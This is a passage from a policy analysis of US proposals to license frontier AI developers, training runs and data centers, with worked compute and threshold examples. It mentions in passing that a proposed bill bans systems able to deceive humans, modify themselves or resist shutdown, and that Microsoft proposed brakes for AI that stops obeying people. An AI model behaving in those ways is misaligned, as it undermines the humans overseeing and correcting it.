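Trahan released a summary of an updated version of the bill on November 19, 2026, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. On December 4, Hashim and colleagues wrote that the revised bill had no binding federal safety standards. Unlike the July version, it would not override stronger state laws. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the original, had not formally signed on. The revision comes no closer to licensing developers than the July text did, though the tier thresholds could still change before Congress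 votes.

California uses revenue alone to decide which frontier developers are large. New York first passed a bill covering developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, then amended it to use California's $500 million revenue test. Large developers in New York must also file a statement of their ownership with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks. Illinois followed with its own law in 2026. *Regulating the Frontier*, a 2026 report from the think tank AEI, describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Requiring companies to get permission would go far beyond anything a state has enacted, and CSIS found that the strictest state bills failed while those that mirrored industry practice passed.

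A revenue test misses a company that has raised a lot of money but sells nothing. Safe Superintelligence, a lab founded in 2024, raised about $3 billion in its first year without a product. *Congress moves at tech pace the FRONTIER Act* treats the new spending test as the fix for this gap, which its author had found in the June draft. But the July text requires a company to meet both tests, so a lab that had spent $5 billion and earned no revenue would stay in the bottom tier. It might move up if interest on its cash counted as revenue, which the bill's definitions do not settle.

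### Example – D and a cheaper rival

Suppose D has spent $6 billion on AI development over the past 36 months, including $2.5 billion last year. Its revenue over that period was $3 billion, including $1.5 billion last year. Its rival E spends $200 million a year, or $600 million over the 36 months, and has earned $40 million in that time.

E put $100 million into computing for its latest model. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent and performs as well as those at Site A, that pays for

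50 million chip-hours × 3,600 seconds × (4 × 10^14) ≈ 7 × 10^25 operations.

That is about a quarter of the computing that went into M, and just under the line in the FRONTIER Act and California's law.

| Test | D | E |
|---|---|---|
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion a year | Covered | Not covered |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Large frontier developer | Not covered |
| California and New York | Large frontier developer | Not covered |

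If E spent about $140 million on computing, it would cross the threshold of 10^26 operations and become a frontier developer. It would then have to publish a report on its model, but would still be too small for the upper tiers.

### Companies below the line

E's model could be as capable as M. In a 2024 study, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, E could match M with a quarter of the computing about 17 months after D trained it. If D needed a license because M was dangerous, E would have an equally dangerous model and no license.

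Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may cover too little once dangerous abilities spread. They think rules for the largest developers would still be needed, because the newest systems would bring risks of their own. If only a few firms behind the frontier were building dangerous systems, a separate set of rules could cover those firms. Otherwise, they recommend heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure and admit they have no very good answer to the wider problem. Their defense justifies rules for D but leaves E unregulated.

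A lower threshold would cover E along with many other companies. In October 2026, the investor David Sacks attacked a draft bill with a threshold of 10^25 operations, which E's model exceeds. He wrote that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that a broad definition burdens relatively benign models. The July FRONTIER Act would let the regulator raise its thresholds but not lower them, so the regulator could not cover E even after deciding that companies of its size had become dangerous.

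A better design would let the agency require a license from a smaller company when it had evidence that one of the company's models was dangerous. Whether a company needed a license would then depend partly on model testing, so companies near the size threshold would have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, unless the law required them to test.

### Affiliates and foreign firms

D might try to stay below a spending threshold by dividing its research among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to ways other fields have dealt with this, such as common-control tests in banking and rules that let courts treat related employers as one enterprise. They expect evasion to be obvious in AI because so few companies are at the frontier.

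That is probably right for simple schemes, provided the drafting is careful. The July FRONTIER Act defines affiliates as entities linked by control "through an intermediary". Read literally, this excludes a subsidiary that D owns directly, which is the simplest arrangement. A court might read the definition more broadly. California's law avoids the problem by covering both direct and indirect control.

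Deals that don't transfer control are harder to catch. Amazon and Google have each invested billions in Anthropic without controlling it, so a common-control test would not add their spending to Anthropic's. In 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an AI startup, and paid about $650 million, mainly to license its technology. Inflection continued as a separate company, so even a strict rule on license transfers would not have covered the deal, because people and know-how moved without a change in ownership. An AI agency could require notice when a licensed developer loses a large share of its key staff.

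Foreign companies pose a problem more of enforcement than of definition. The FRONTIER Act covers any entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce, but an American agency may find it hard to inspect a laboratory abroad or collect a fine there. The agency can do more if the company sells its service in the United States, since a license could be a condition of selling there. The EU already requires most foreign providers to appoint a representative in the EU before they put a general-purpose model on the market there.

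The nuclear rule on foreign ownership is much stricter. In 2012, an NRC licensing board refused a license for a third reactor at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland because a French company wholly owned the applicant. A ban like that would suit AI poorly because it would cut Americans off from useful foreign services without stopping foreign developers from working in their own countries.

### Entrenchment of incumbents

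A license that costs $20 million to obtain would take a tenth of E's annual AI budget and less than 1% of D's. Incumbents might also influence what counts as a qualified company, so that the agency expects a security department or testing program like D's. E might then have to copy D's method to get a license, even if its own were safer and cheaper.

Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that a high spending threshold spares startups and reduces the pressure toward market concentration. The threshold does protect a company while it is small, but E would reach it just as it became a serious competitor to D, and a six-month delay could then put it a generation of models behind. The FRONTIER Act gives a company that newly qualifies as large 90 days to publish its framework, and E could keep working during that time, whereas under a licensing law it might have to stop and wait for a license.

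The history of other licensed industries suggests that licensing could help keep competitors out, though it does not show that licensing alone does so. In 2012, the NRC approved construction of new reactors for the first time since 1978, at Vogtle. High costs and weak demand for new plants explain much of that gap. In banking, Federal Reserve economists Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich found that only seven new banks opened in the United States from 2009 to 2013, compared with more than a hundred a year before that. They estimated that at least three quarters of the decline would have happened without any change in regulation, because of low interest rates and a weak economy.

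An agency could reduce the harm by giving a growing company a provisional license, with basic security conditions, as soon as the company applied. The license would stay in force until the agency decided on the application. The law could also entitle any applicant that met published standards to a full license, as aviation law does for aircraft designs. The agency would then have little discretion to protect D by refusing E a license. E would still have to pay for its application, but a legislature could lower that cost by basing fees on revenue.

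## Permitting each training run

A training permit would require a developer to get approval for each run, whereas a developer license would let it start even its most ambitious model yet without asking anyone. The agency would examine the plan for the run, approve or refuse it, and keep the power to stop the run partway through.

The best argument for permitting each training run is that the regulator can refuse before the model exists. There are no weights yet for anyone to steal, publish or misuse. No hospital or bank depends on the model, so an order to stop costs the developer money but cuts off no users. After the run, the developer has a finished product and investors who expect a return, and it will fight a refusal much harder. A training permit also covers models that the developer never releases, which the MONITOR Act would not cover.

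The drawback is that the agency has to decide before training, when it knows least about the model, and so must rely on a forecast. US regulators already make decisions this way for drug trials and for some experiments on dangerous germs.

### Drug trials and clinical holds

A company that wants to test an unapproved drug on people files an investigational new drug application with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The application sets out the animal studies, the manufacturing method, any earlier human use and a protocol for each planned trial. The company may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the FDA objects. For a later trial of the same drug, the company submits a new protocol and can start once an ethics board has approved it, without another 30-day wait.

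Drug trials grow in stages. The first usually involves 20 to 80 people, and the last can involve several thousand. To set the first dose, FDA guidance recommends taking the highest dose that did animals no harm, converting it to a human equivalent and normally dividing by ten.

The FDA can stop a trial with a clinical hold, which is an order to delay or suspend it. It can do so if the trial poses an unreasonable and significant risk to participants, or if the company hasn't supplied enough information for the FDA to judge the risk. The second ground would be very useful to an AI agency. The FDA can impose a hold by telephone and has 30 days to explain it in writing. During the hold, the company may not recruit anyone new, and it must take existing participants off the drug unless the FDA decides that continuing is safer for them. Once the company has answered every point, the FDA has 30 days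 to reply, and the trial stays stopped until the FDA agrees that it can resume.

For example, AstraZeneca paused its COVID-19 vaccine trials in September 2020 after a British volunteer fell seriously ill. The British trial resumed within a week, but the FDA did not let the American one restart until October 23. The delay was harmful, but nobody lost a treatment they already relied on.

Advance review can also fail. In 2006, British regulators allowed a first human trial of an antibody called TGN1412, and six healthy men suffered multiple organ failure after receiving a dose 500 times smaller than the one that had proved safe in animals. Predictions about a large AI model based on smaller ones could go wrong in the same way, so the power to stop a training run partway matters as much as the initial permission.

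### Restricted experiments

The US select agent rules cover laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, such as anthrax and Ebola virus. A laboratory must register, and its staff must pass a security check. It also needs approval for each experiment of a few restricted kinds, such as making a listed pathogen resistant to a drug if that could make the disease harder to control. The laboratory submits a written request with supporting scientific information and must wait for a decision, however long that takes.

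The rules also forbid a laboratory from possessing the products of a restricted experiment it carried out without approval. A training permit would need a similar clause, because otherwise a developer could break the rules, pay a fine and keep the weights.

These rules depend on honest reporting and good records, since an unapproved experiment looks much like an approved one from outside. The University of Wisconsin–Madison paid a $40,000 federal fine after one of its laboratories made drug-resistant *Brucella* bacteria without permission. A large training run is easier to notice because it occupies thousands of chips for weeks.

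The biologists' task is easier in another way, because they can describe the worrying experiments in advance. A single training run can produce a model that is good at both helping programmers and hacking. An AI agency couldn't write a short list of dangerous runs, so most proposals instead use the amount of computing to decide which runs need a permit.

### What the permit would contain

An application for a training permit would probably state:

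- how much computing the developer plans to use, and at which sites;
- the size of the model and the sources of its training data, including text written by other models;
- the later stages of training, and how much computing each will take;
- a forecast of the model's abilities in areas such as hacking, biology and AI research, with evidence from smaller runs;
- the security around the weights, starting with the first saved copy;
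- the points at which the run will pause for tests, and the results that would stop it.

The agency would have to keep much of this confidential, as the FDA does with drug applications. A 30-day review would cause very little delay if the developer applied while still preparing the run.

Developers can forecast some results of a training run well. For GPT-4, in 2023, OpenAI predicted the final loss (the model's average error in predicting the next token) from models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems. But OpenAI reported that some abilities remained hard to predict. On one reasoning test, for example, models had done worse as they got larger, until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Nobody has a comparable method for forecasting whether a model will be able to hack into a bank's computers.

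Forecasts that extend past trends can also be wrong because the trend changes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). A developer that used the older trend in its permit application would probably have underestimated how capable its model would be.

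The forecast is still useful as a commitment. If the model does much better on a dangerous task than the developer predicted, the agency should pause the run even if the result is below the danger threshold, because the developer evidently doesn't understand what it is making.

Testing at set points has a precedent in the industry. Anthropic's 2023 safety policy required tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that adjusts for better algorithms, and at least every three months. Tests in the middle of a run tend to underestimate a model's abilities, because it hasn't yet had the later training that teaches it to follow instructions and work through long tasks. The permit should therefore require the developer to give a copy of the model some of this training before testing it.

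An agency that refuses to let a run continue must decide what happens to the saved copies of the model. Deleting them all is the safest choice, but it destroys the evidence and leaves the developer little to recover if it wins an appeal. If the developer keeps them, it still holds the model that the agency considered too dangerous to finish. A sensible compromise would be to seal one copy under joint control until the appeal ends, delete the other recent copies, and let the developer return to the last one that passed its tests.

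### Example – D's half-finished run

Suppose that D's new run will use 6 × 10^26 operations, twice as many as M required, and that the permit requires tests at each quarter of the total. At the halfway test, the model finds flaws in software far more reliably than D forecast, so the agency suspends the permit.

D has spent about $420 million on computing, given the speed of Site A's chips and a price of $2 per chip-hour. Going back to the copy saved at the first quarter would waste half of that. Leaving all of Site A's chips idle during the suspension would cost D $4.8 million a day, but D could use them to serve M instead, and M's customers would not notice any change.

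The half-finished model has already used as much computing as M did in total, so it could be more capable than anything D sells. Pausing at quarter marks is therefore a poor choice for very large runs. The first pause should come before the run uses more computing than the largest model the agency has already examined, whatever fraction of the total that is.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

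Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced this bill on September 3, 2026 (Office of Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*), and introduced it three weeks later. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats won a majority in November, and Casar has since called for a narrower bill on AI that builds better AI.

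What happens after the pause is most relevant to permits, and descriptions of it differ:

- Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes rules under which firms submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment.
- Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, describes a permitting process that would give AI labs credentials to work on "advanced" AI.
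- Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their bill, mention "model review processes" and monitoring at all stages of a system's life, but no training permit.

A requirement to submit a plan for each system would resemble a training permit if the department could refuse the plan. Credentials for labs would be closer to a developer license, and final approval before deployment would be a model license. The department would have a lot of freedom to choose among these when writing its rules. According to Wilkins, it could also adjust the threshold for "advanced" AI as the technology changed, and labs would have to give it complete access to their infrastructure, including data centers.

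The bill's prohibitions may leave little for the department to permit. They cover any system with at least one of six listed "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the capacity to automate or greatly speed up AI research, help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify the system's own functions. According to Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even for internal use.

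Reason objects that the bill would outlaw systems that the leading labs already use. The objection is strong because the sponsors claimed in their own press release that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. If the department read the text literally, it would have to refuse most applications to train a frontier model. The sponsors could fix this by defining each trait as a measured level of ability, which would also give developers something to test for during a run.

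The ban on possession covers saved copies, much as the select agent rules do. Sanders and Casar would have the agency supervise the destruction of any superintelligence and the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as resisting shutdown. Removal is hard to verify with current methods. Researchers have repeatedly found that a little further training can restore abilities that a developer thought it had removed.

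The penalties are far heavier than for an ordinary permit violation. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. According to Reason, the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. This is a serious problem for training, because a researcher can't be sure what abilities a run will produce. A safer design would reserve prison for people who train without a permit, continue after an order to stop, or hide test results.

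### Other proposals

In a 2025 paper on four institutions for governing frontier AI, Haydn Belfield suggests risk assessments and pre-approvals as next steps for national regulation based on compute. This resembles the FDA's system, and a government could introduce it in stages by requiring only the assessment at first. The developer would then have to think about the risks and record its forecast, and the agency could learn how accurate these forecasts were before it began refusing runs.

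*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan from the campaign group ControlAI, is much stricter. It includes a training license within a wider licensing system meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. It would also prohibit AI systems that improve other AI systems at machine speed, which resembles the first item on the Sanders-Casar list. ControlAI wants each run approved to keep all of them below a ceiling, whereas the FDA expects many of the drugs it lets companies test to reach the market.

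The SAFE AI Act would regulate the pace of AI development. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the bill on November 19, 2026. The Office of Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) proposes civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The discussion draft that followed would also let the regulator limit the inputs to AI development and how fast capabilities grow. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, according to Hashim and colleagues.

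Limits on inputs alone would not hold capabilities still. If the computing needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a developer that may never exceed 3 × 10^26 operations still gains the equivalent of

2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8 times

more computing each year from better algorithms. To cancel this out, the regulator would have to cut the limit by about 65% a year. A limit on capability growth avoids that problem, but the regulator could enforce it only by testing during or after a run, and it would need a scale on which to measure growth. Training permits with fixed test points would be a practical way to apply either limit.

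### Where the compute figure comes from

All of these schemes need some way to decide which runs are large enough to matter. The usual estimate, which puts M at about 3 × 10^26 operations, is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

When a model processes a token, each parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

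The formula works well for ordinary models. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which matches the figure Meta published.

Counting training operations takes more care for models that use only some of their parameters on each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, so its training took about 3 × 10^24 operations. Counting all the parameters would give 6 × 10^25 and wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold.

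### What the figure leaves out

Ball and Ramakrishnan list several kinds of computing that a training threshold may miss or count inconsistently, including generating synthetic data, failed and restarted runs, reinforcement learning and continual learning. In reinforcement learning, the developer has the model attempt tasks and then adjusts it toward the attempts that scored well. In continual learning, the developer keeps training a model after releasing it.

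Suppose D did all of these while making and running M. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and generating one and then training on it takes about eight.

| What D did | Operations |
|---|---|
| Trained M on 33 trillion tokens | 3.0 × 10^26 |
| Had an older model with 1 trillion parameters write 60 trillion tokens, and kept the best tenth for M's training data | 1.2 × 10^26 |
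| Abandoned an earlier attempt at M a quarter of the way through | 0.7 × 10^26 |
| Used reinforcement learning on 10 trillion tokens that M generated | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| Retrained M every week for a year on 200 billion new tokens | 0.9 × 10^26 |
| Total | 7.0 × 10^26 |

The full total is more than twice the usual figure. M is above California's threshold either way, so the difference matters more for a company like E, whose model was just under it. If E's other work was in the same proportion as M's, its total would be about 1.6 × 10^26, well over the threshold.

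Some of these items have easy answers. A permit should count the compute used for reinforcement learning and later retraining, as California's law does. Otherwise, a developer could avoid needing one by doing a small first run and adding the rest afterwards. Each of D's weekly updates is far below any current threshold for frontier models, but they add up. An abandoned run should need its own permit, but it should not count toward the finished model if the developer threw the weights away, because all it contributed to that model was the experience the developer gained.

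Restarts are mostly a smaller problem. Meta's Llama 3 run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, but the software resumed from saved copies of the model, and the chips still did useful work more than 90% of the time.

The hardest question to settle is whether to count the computing used to generate synthetic data. Counting it makes sense when a strong model writes material to teach a weaker one, since some of the stronger model's training carries over. But a developer that buys a dataset may not know how much computing went into it.

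A bill's wording can accidentally decide which computation counts toward a training run. A 2024 model bill from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, put systems in its "medium-concern" tier if they used at least 10^24 operations in the "final training run". Read literally, that excludes the computation spent on earlier attempts and on generating synthetic data. The blogger thezvi, in *RTFB*, thought the threshold was too low, and it would now cover a great many ordinary models. The bill did not rely on compute alone, since it also had a higher tier based on dangerous capabilities or closeness to the frontier.

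The count is also a weaker guide to what a model can do than it used to be. The legal researcher Nicholas Caputo argues that the link between capability and the scale of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, is weakening. DeepSeek, for example, used reinforcement learning to turn its V3 model into the reasoning model R1, and one early version's score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. DeepSeek put the cost of this extra training at $294,000, compared with about $5.6 million for V3. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier, because OpenAI had put more effort into the later stages of training.

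Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work besides the final training of released models. A permit for each large run would leave small experiments unregulated, which is good for research. But the agency wouldn't learn about discoveries from those experiments that make the next large run more dangerous.

### Compute as a first filter

In a 2024 paper on training compute thresholds, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend compute as an initial filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look. Regulators then use other evidence to decide what the developer must do. A filter can be wrong fairly often and still be useful, provided that a wrongly selected developer faces only some paperwork and a delay of a few weeks. Compute suits this role because an inspector can check the developer's figure against the number of chips and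 the length of the run.

The best recent evidence for this view comes from Matthias Mertens and colleagues at MIT, who analyzed 809 language models released between 2022 and 2025. They found that higher training compute explained 80 to 90% of the differences in performance at the frontier, where developers' own techniques mattered much less than many people assume. A 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that many of the efficiency gains of the past decade depended on scale, and that progress in small models had been far slower than earlier estimates implied. If so, a company well below the frontier can't easily catch up through better techniques alone.

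Away from the frontier, however, Mertens and colleagues found that better techniques greatly reduce the computing needed to reach a fixed level of capability. Even two models from the same company could differ more than fortyfold in efficiency. Compute is therefore a good way to find the training runs most likely to produce something new, but a poor way to find every model that can do a particular dangerous thing. A training permit mainly requires finding those runs, since E's attempt to match a model that the agency has already studied is less urgent than D's attempt to double it.

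A fixed threshold would eventually give the agency too much work. In 2025, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. They also forecast that a threshold that rose with the largest training run so far would cover a median of only 14 to 16 new models a year. An agency could give each a serious review, with test points and inspectors.

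A workable rule might therefore require a permit for any run at least a tenth as large as the largest known run, and a short notice for any run above 10^25 operations. After D's new run, the permit threshold would be 6 × 10^25 operations. E would need a permit for its latest model, and a much smaller company would only have to file a notice. The agency could review a smaller run if its notice described something unusual, such as training aimed at biology or at automating AI research.

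## Licensing the data center

A training permit works only if the developer applies for it. If a company started a large run without one, the agency might not find out until the company released the model. A data-center license would cover the site's operator, which knows who is using its chips and can switch the chips off.

Large sites are hard to hide. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, D's Site A draws about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. Epoch AI tracks the world's largest AI data centers from satellite photographs and public permits. An inspector can count the chips and compare the electricity bill with the operator's reports, whereas nobody can tell how dangerous a model is by looking at its weights. The operator can also cut off a customer that refuses to cooperate. A site license works the same way however a developer describes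 its models or divides up its subsidiaries.

Most large sites take years to plan and build, so an agency has time to set conditions before the chips arrive. But in 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI said it had converted a former factory in Memphis into a 100,000-chip data center in 122 days.

### Microsoft's blueprint

The idea goes back to *Governing AI* (2023), a policy blueprint that Microsoft published a week after OpenAI's chief executive asked Congress to license the most capable models. Microsoft endorsed that request and wanted to license the data centers where such models are developed as well, because it thought a model license would be hard to enforce otherwise. One such data center was Microsoft's own, near Des Moines, Iowa, where OpenAI had developed GPT-4 on a supercomputer that Microsoft built for it with more than 10,000 graphics chips.

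To get a license, an operator would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and safety design, and possibly for export controls. Microsoft suggested several continuing duties:

- protecting the models on the site from attack, and sharing information about threats with the developer and the regulator;
- knowing which customers were using a model, at least for sensitive purposes;
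- reporting heavy use of computing that looked like a large training run;
- helping to enforce export controls;
- being able to step in if an AI system that controlled critical infrastructure stopped obeying people.

The last duty applies after training, when a model is running. AI systems that controlled a power grid or a water system could run only in licensed data centers. The developer would build a "safety brake" into the system, and the data center's operator would have a separate one in case the first failed.

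Microsoft sells cloud computing, so the proposal would have kept some customers away from competitors that couldn't get a license. Microsoft partly answered this concern by saying that developers and infrastructure operators could qualify for their own licenses. That helps a company as large as D, but its smaller rival E would probably have to rent from a licensed provider.

The Northlines reported that Microsoft repeated the proposal in a version of the blueprint for India. The US Congress has not enacted it. By February 2025, the company was arguing about export rules instead. Its president, Brad Smith, supported requiring that advanced American chips abroad be kept in secure data centers, but urged the Trump administration to drop limits on how many chips most countries could receive.

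### Approved data centers abroad

The closest the United States has come to licensing AI data centers is an export program. Since 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had required licenses to send advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. In October 2024, BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* let data centers in many of these countries apply for approval in advance. An approved site, or "validated end user", could receive chips without a separate license for each shipment. Sites in China and other countries under a US arms embargo could not apply. BIS expected about ten applications.

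To apply, the operator had to list its current and potential customers, explain how much computing each use would need, and describe its guards, cybersecurity, staff vetting and suppliers. The host country's government had to give the United States assurances about how the site would use the technology. Officials from four departments reviewed the application, and the approval letter set conditions for that site. BIS would list each approved data center's name and location in the regulations, according to its announcement of the program.

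An approved operator could have to promise to:

- keep up agreed physical and computer security;
- refuse access to people working for organizations or countries of concern;
- keep the computing power it provided to them below set limits;
- let US officials inspect the site.

Every six months, the operator also had to report which chips it had received, how it was using them, and what each customer was doing with its share. Few domestic AI proposals would give a regulator this much information.

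BIS could revise, suspend or revoke an approval, in whole or in part. An operator's statements in its application counted as continuing promises, so the operator had to report any material change promptly. Congress has exempted export-control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its rules on suspending licenses. An operator facing suspension would therefore have had much weaker legal protection than the holder of an ordinary domestic license.

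Under the 2024 rule, a data center that lost approval would mainly have lost the ability to receive new chips without individual licenses. The rule did not require it to switch off the chips it already had. In mid-2026, Commerce announced that it would enforce license requirements for chips going to Chinese companies' operations outside China. That guidance likewise did not require data centers to stop using chips they had already received, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. Export controls are strongest against a site that still needs to expand or replace its equipment. A domestic license could be much stronger, because the statute could forbid an unlicensed site to operate at all.

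### The diffusion rule and its replacement

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which extended this system to most of the world and created two kinds of approved operator. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes "universal" status, a single authorization that companies from the United States and certain allies could get to build data centers in many countries. "National" status covered one country at a time. The guidelines for both, in *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* of the export regulations, called for a good record or a credible plan on security, export compliance and human rights.

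The diffusion rule also limited the quantity of chips. A company with universal status had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing in the United States and close allies, and no more than 7% in any other single country. BIS could therefore have refused chips to a secure site because its country had reached a limit. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

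The text stayed in the regulations until November 19, 2026, when BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it and introduced new controls. A supplier now needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center abroad if it knows the site will provide a significant amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Suppliers also need a license to send these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. The requirement for those five countries does not apply to chips for American companies if the supplier files certain reports.

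The first control closes a large gap. BIS had said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export. A Chinese company that couldn't buy a chip could therefore rent one in a third country, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The new license formally covers a shipment of chips, not a data center. But according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), whether a supplier needs one depends on whom the data center serves, and the control can apply again if the use changes after the chips arrive. Sites that already provide large amounts of computing to the restricted companies have until February 17, 2027 to get a license, or they "face future export restrictions". An exception covers commercial recommender systems,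 such as software that suggests products in an online shop.

The status of the 2024 approval program is less clear. Gayed (2026) wrote in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investment newsletter, that the November rule deleted it too, but BIS's summary of the rule mentions only the diffusion rule.

None of these export rules requires D to get approval for Site A if the site is in the United States. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a LawAI memorandum, describes one way a president might try to license domestic computing without a new statute. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, lets the president allocate materials and facilities for national defense, so the government could in theory allocate chips only to companies that met its licensing requirements. The memorandum calls this unlikely and an unprecedentedly aggressive use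 of the law. No president has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War.

### From a training threshold to a site threshold

Suppose a legislature wants to license every data center that could carry out a run of 10^26 operations. Site A has 100,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10^15 operations per second. In practice, a training run might achieve 40% of that speed, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. The site therefore delivers

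100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations per second.

At that rate, 10^26 operations take about 29 days, and model M's run takes about 86. But a site with a tenth as many chips could also reach 10^26 if it ran for 289 days. The regulator has to decide how long a run it wants to cover, and can then work backward:

chips = training threshold ÷ (top speed × share achieved × seconds in the run).

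| Longest run the regulator wants to cover | Chips needed for 10^26 operations | Top speed of the whole site, in operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 96,000 | 9.6 × 10^19 |
| 90 days | 32,000 | 3.2 × 10^19 |
| 180 days | 16,000 | 1.6 × 10^19 |
| 365 days | 7,900 | 0.8 × 10^19 |

A limit of 180 days seems reasonable, since most frontier runs last a few months. The law should state the threshold as a speed, not a number of chips, because newer chips are faster. It should also specify the size of the numbers the chips process. Many chips perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so an operator could report two different speeds for the same site.

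President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used both kinds of threshold. Developers had to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and companies had to report computing clusters with a top speed of at least 10^20 operations per second. Site A would have exactly met the cluster threshold. A site half its size would have been exempt, although it could have completed a 10^26 run in 58 days. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

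The November 2026 export rule has a much lower threshold. BIS measures chips by "total processing performance", which is their speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers they process. This largely removes the problem of 8-bit and 16-bit speeds. If the speed of Site A's chips is for 16-bit numbers, each chip scores 1,000 × 16 = 16,000. The rule's threshold is 12,000,000, or

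12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips.

It would take 750 chips, running at 40% of their top speed, more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. A threshold that low makes sense for denying computing to particular foreign companies, but if it triggered domestic licensing, it would cover many university and business sites that could never train a frontier model.

Even the 180-day threshold would cover sites that spend all their time serving customers, because it is based on a site's capacity rather than its actual use. An agency could therefore require only registration and basic security at 1.6 × 10^19 operations per second. It could require a full license, with inspections and regular reports on use, at a higher speed or when the operator wanted to host a training run of more than 10^26 operations.

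### The AI Data Center Moratorium Act

A 2026 bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would stop the construction of AI data centers instead of licensing them. According to *Section by Section*, a summary of the bill, it would cover facilities that develop or operate AI models "at scale", as well as any facility with a peak load above 20 megawatts that uses high-performance server racks or liquid cooling.

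At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, 20 megawatts supports about 14,000 chips, which could perform 10^26 operations in about 200 days. This puts the power threshold close to the 180-day threshold in the table, although the bill's sponsors were also considering electricity prices and the environment. An inspector can measure power more easily than computing speed, but power becomes a worse guide to it as chips get more efficient. The alternative test is vague because the summary does not define how much AI work counts as "at scale".

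No builder could get an exemption by showing that its site was safe. The ban would last until Congress passed a law that expressly ended it, and that law would have to meet a long list of conditions:

- The government must review and approve AI products before release.
- Policies must prevent AI from displacing workers, and the public must share in the wealth that AI companies create.
- Data centers must not raise utility bills or worsen climate change.
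- Local residents must be able to reject a project.
- Builders must use union labor and receive no taxpayer subsidies.

The first condition amounts to a model license, so the bill would use a construction ban to press Congress into regulating models. Meanwhile, D could keep training at Site A and complete about a dozen runs of 10^26 operations in a year, while a newcomer would have to rent space or buy an existing site. The ban also covers upgrades, but the summary applies it to "new AI data center projects", so it is unclear whether D could replace Site A's chips with faster ones. If it could, the ban would slow D even less.

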